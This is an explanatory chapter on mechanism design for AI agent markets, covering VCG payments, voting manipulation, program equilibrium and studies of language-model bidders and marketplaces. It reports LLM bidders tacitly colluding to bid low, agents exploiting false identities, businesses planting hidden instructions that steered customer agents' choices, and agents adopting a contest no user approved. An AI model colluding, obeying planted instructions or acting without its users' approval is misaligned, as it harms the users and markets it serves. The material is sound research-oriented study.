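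The textbook applies VCG to a buyer who wants to send goods from A to F. Each link belongs to a different shipper, and only that shipper knows its cost. The true costs are AB 3, AC 2, BD 2, BE 1, CE 3, CF 5, DF 2 and EF 1, so the cheapest route is A–B–E–F, which costs 5. The buyer pays each shipper on that route the cost of the cheapest route that avoids the shipper's link, minus the other shippers' costs on the chosen route.

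| Link | Own cost | Best route without it | Others' costs on chosen route | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| BE | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| EF | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

If BE claimed a cost of 1.5, it would still receive 2, and if it claimed 3, the buyer would go through C instead. EF and BE have equal costs, but EF earns more because it is harder to replace.

To get honest bids, the buyer pays 9 for a route that costs 5. The gap can be much wider. If ten shippers with costs of 1 each form a route, and a single rival offers another for 11, each of the ten receives 11 minus the other nine shippers' total cost of 9, which is 2. The buyer therefore pays 20, nearly twice the rival's price.

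### What honest reporting can achieve

The revelation principle explains why theorists concentrate on mechanisms that ask agents for their preferences. If any mechanism produces a given result in dominant strategies, so does one in which agents report their preferences and do best by telling the truth. The designer builds the second mechanism by having it take each agent's reported preferences and apply the strategy that agent would have used in the first, including any misreporting.

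The principle also holds for Bayes–Nash equilibrium. In an auction where winners pay their own bids and three agents' values are spread evenly from zero upwards, each agent in equilibrium bids two thirds of its value. The seller could instead ask the agents for their values and bid two thirds of each reported value on their behalf. No agent would then gain by misreporting its value if the others report truthfully. But agents may not want to reveal their exact values to a seller they will meet again, and the mechanism has to do all the calculations the agents would have done.

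Under some voting rules, people can do better by misreporting their preferences. Shoham and Leyton-Brown imagine four children choosing between the arcade, basketball and a car ride. The option with the most votes wins, and ties go to whichever comes first in the alphabet.

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will and Liam | Basketball | Arcade | Car ride |
| Vic | Arcade | Car ride | Basketball |
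| Ray | Car ride | Arcade | Basketball |

If all four vote honestly, basketball wins with two votes. If Ray votes for the arcade instead, the arcade ties with basketball and wins the tie-break, a result Ray prefers. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, changing the counting rule can't prevent this in general. The theorem applies when there are at least three options, each can win under some set of preferences, and voters may rank the options in any order. Under those conditions, the only deterministic rule that makes honest voting a dominant strategy for everyone is a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences decide the result.

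The theorem does not apply to the second-price auction because the auction uses payments and bidders' preferences are restricted. Every bidder prefers to pay less, and none cares which rival wins.

### Where mechanisms break

VCG can run at a loss. If a buyer values a machine at 100 and the seller's cost is 20, VCG charges the buyer 20 and pays the seller 100, so someone else has to supply the other 80. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, from the section on bargaining, implies that without such a subsidy, no voluntary mechanism can guarantee that trade happens exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

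Computing the best option can also take too long. With 30 items that agents value in combination, each agent may have to report values for over a billion bundles, and finding the best allocation is NP-hard. An auctioneer could use a faster approximate method, but honesty then usually stops being a dominant strategy. An agent can gain by lying, though only if its lie leads the method to a better allocation. In Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen's "second-chance" mechanism, each agent therefore submits its values along with a small program that suggests alternative reports, and the auctioneer keeps the best allocation that any of the reports produces. An agent with limited computing power then has no reason to lie, because its program can test any lie the agent thinks might help.

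The proofs that honesty is an agent's best strategy also assume that each agent acts alone. In the second-price auction, the agents who value the item at 10 and 8 dollars can form a bidding ring. If the one with the lower value stays out, the price falls from 8 dollars to 5, and they can share the 3 dollars saved. Bidders may not need an explicit agreement. Fish and colleagues put two language-model bidders through 300 rounds of an auction in which winners pay their own bids. Under one prompt, the bidders often bid well below their values and earned an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent under another prompt.

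An agent that can act under several names can collude with itself. Suppose one town resident would pay 100 for a road and another would pay 90 to prevent it. VCG builds the road and charges the first resident 90. If that resident also registers under a second name and reports another 100, the road would still win if either one of the two reports were removed, so neither name pays anything. The trick is risky, because if the opponent's value were 160, each name would pay 60, for a total of 120, which is more than the road is worth to the resident.

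False names are a greater threat with software agents, which can create accounts in bulk. A bidder can't benefit from false names in a second-price auction for a single item, because an extra bid can only raise the price. But the seller in the example can raise its revenue from 8 to 9 by entering a fake bid of 9.

### Changing a game that already exists

Often a designer can only add to an existing game, but sometimes promising payments is enough to change the outcome. In another example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, two agents choose between a fast server worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and sharing a server halves its value. The designer promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 the same amount if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now dominant for agent 1 and the slow one for agent 2, so they choose different servers and the designer pays nothing.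 Such free promises can only steer agents to an outcome that was already a Nash equilibrium, so they can't bring about (C, C) in the congestion game.

Suppose both internet users sign a contract requiring anyone who runs D, the defective version, to pay the other compensation worth 2 milliseconds of delay.

| | User 2 runs C | User 2 runs D |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 runs C | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| User 1 runs D | −2, −2 | −3, −3 |

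C is now dominant, as it would be with any compensation above 1. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, signing is safe, because a refusal by either leaves them at −3 each. In equilibrium nobody breaks the contract, so the enforcer never has to act, but it must be ready to. Requiring both signatures matters because payments that each player can promise without the other's consent don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, according to a proof that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

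A mediator changes the game without payments. Each user may let the mediator choose for them. If both do, it cooperates on behalf of both, and if only one does, it defects on that user's behalf.

| | Mediator | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | −1, −1 | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |
| C | −4, 0 | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| D | −3, −3 | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than running C or D, whatever the other user does, and it is better than both if the other user also delegates. Both users running D is still an equilibrium, though, because a user gains nothing by delegating when the other runs D.

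Reputation works when users keep meeting new partners who can see their records. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, and partners run D against anyone known to have cheated. A known cheat then waits 3 milliseconds per round instead of 1, a loss worth 2 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 8 today. If one defection in four becomes known, the expected loss is 2. Subtracting it from every payoff for running D gives:

| | User 2 runs C | User 2 runs D |
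|---|---|---|
| User 1 runs C | −1, −1 | −4, −2 |
| User 1 runs D | −2, −4 | −5, −5 |

C is dominant here too, but it wouldn't be if fewer than one defection in eight became known. The record also has to show whether a user ran D against an honest partner or a known cheat. Otherwise, punishing cheats would ruin the punisher's own reputation.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, can show each other their code. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. One such program plays C if the other program's text is identical to its own and D otherwise. If both players submit it, they both play C and get −1 each. A player who submits anything else faces D and gets at most −3, so both players submitting it is an equilibrium, even in a single round.

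The comparison is fragile because one extra space in the code leads to mutual defection. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that runs C with a small probability ε, without simulating its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. The chain of simulations then stops after 1/ε levels on average. In the congestion game, an opponent that always runs D against this program gets −3(1 − ε) on average and one that always runs C gets −1, so cooperation is worthwhile if ε is at most 2/3.

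Language models don't fit this scheme well. A model's weights can in principle be inspected, but nobody can reliably predict its behavior from them. Simulating the other agent is more practical, provided each side can verify that the copy it tests matches the agent it will face.

### Four devices compared

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues proved that if every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, adding any one of repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts gives the game a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough, and the proof for reputation uses records that also cover partners' earlier partners.

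The devices led to very different levels of cooperation among language models. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted on the proposals and then decided whether to use the winner. The table compares repetition with the other devices on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Device | Six models, equally common | After higher-earning models spread |
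|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation failed because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against agents that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no record. Extra information about partners' partners, which should help in theory, made the results slightly worse.

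Contracts worked well partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. Contracts also moved money between players, sometimes unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, a result the researchers attribute partly to Claude being too generous.

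These results overstate how well contracts and mediators would work in a real market, because the experimenters' software enforced every contract and no mediator could cheat. Agents in a real market would need someone to enforce contracts and prevent mediators from cheating.

### Do the proofs hold for language models?

A dominant strategy requires less of an agent than an equilibrium does, but the agent still has to recognise it. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared five models with human results they reconstructed from published experiments. For auctions where bidders know only their own values, the table shows the average distance between actual and theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid.

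| Bidder | Winner pays own bid | Winner pays second-highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

The auction with a dominant strategy was much easier for people and for the three large models without built-in reasoning. But in the second-price auction, people who didn't bid their true value mostly bid too much, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too little.

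In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) report that the plans models wrote before bidding likely explain their low bids. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. They then tried an ascending auction with the same winner and nearly the same price, in which the price rises in small steps and each agent only has to say whether it stays in. While the price is below an agent's value for the item, the agent can't lose by staying for another step and can't gain by leaving. With values of up to $49, Gemma 3 27B's average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30, and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50.

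Explaining the sealed-bid rule also helped. When the prompt said that a bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays, the average error across four models fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the agents to think about their opponents raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. Zhu and colleagues saw similar gains from explanation when models ranked schools under a procedure that makes honest ranking a dominant strategy. Telling the models that a rejection only sends a student's application on to the next school reduced wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent.

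They chose older models that still make mistakes, and found that more capable ones were already close to truthful. So for simple rules with a dominant strategy, the proofs are becoming better predictors of what agents do. But an agent can identify the right strategy and still fail to use it. In Shah and colleagues' ascending auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy but never completed the step-by-step bidding, so it recorded no bids.

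### A marketplace of agents

Most markets have looser rules than an auction. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers search among agents for 300 businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating, and gains nothing if any requirement is unmet.

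When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the agents did worse. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

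The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60 to 100 per cent of the time across models. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the smallest they report was about 4.5-fold. If customers' agents don't compare offers, a business gains more by replying faster than by lowering its price. This habit may also explain why longer lists hurt, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

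A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them together, as a sealed-bid auction does. This might remove the advantage of arriving first, because GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results. It wouldn't stop manipulation. Some businesses hid instructions in their descriptions for customers' agents to choose them, and those businesses often received all the payments from GPT-4o and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

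### Who builds the institutions

Human markets depend on courts, reputations and shared norms that took a very long time to develop. Anthropic argues that agents won't acquire equivalents just by becoming more intelligent, or by each being well aligned on its own. Some institutions may arise without a designer, since Anthropic's agents devised a contest to end their conflict over a program, but no user had approved the contest. Anthropic wants people to work out what agents need early and deliberately. It expects that they will otherwise find out after interactions between agents far outnumber those between people.

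How far anyone can set the rules depends on who controls the agents. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. A single organisation that runs every agent can inspect and stop any of them. Several organisations can agree on conditions of entry, a way to settle disputes, and shared systems for identity and monitoring. On the open internet, no authority covers everyone, so an organisation can either restrict its agent severely or let it deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards.

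A contract like the one for the two internet users is feasible in the first two situations, where someone can collect the compensation. In the third, agents would have to rely mainly on reputation, which worked worst in CoopEval and which false names can corrupt. Gradient Institute warns that one agent could register several identities that vouch for one another. It also notes that open networks need registers and reputation systems, which are not yet widely established. Its proposed controls include limiting each person to one root credential and linking every agent to its owner. A bad record would then stay with the owner, even after a change of agent.
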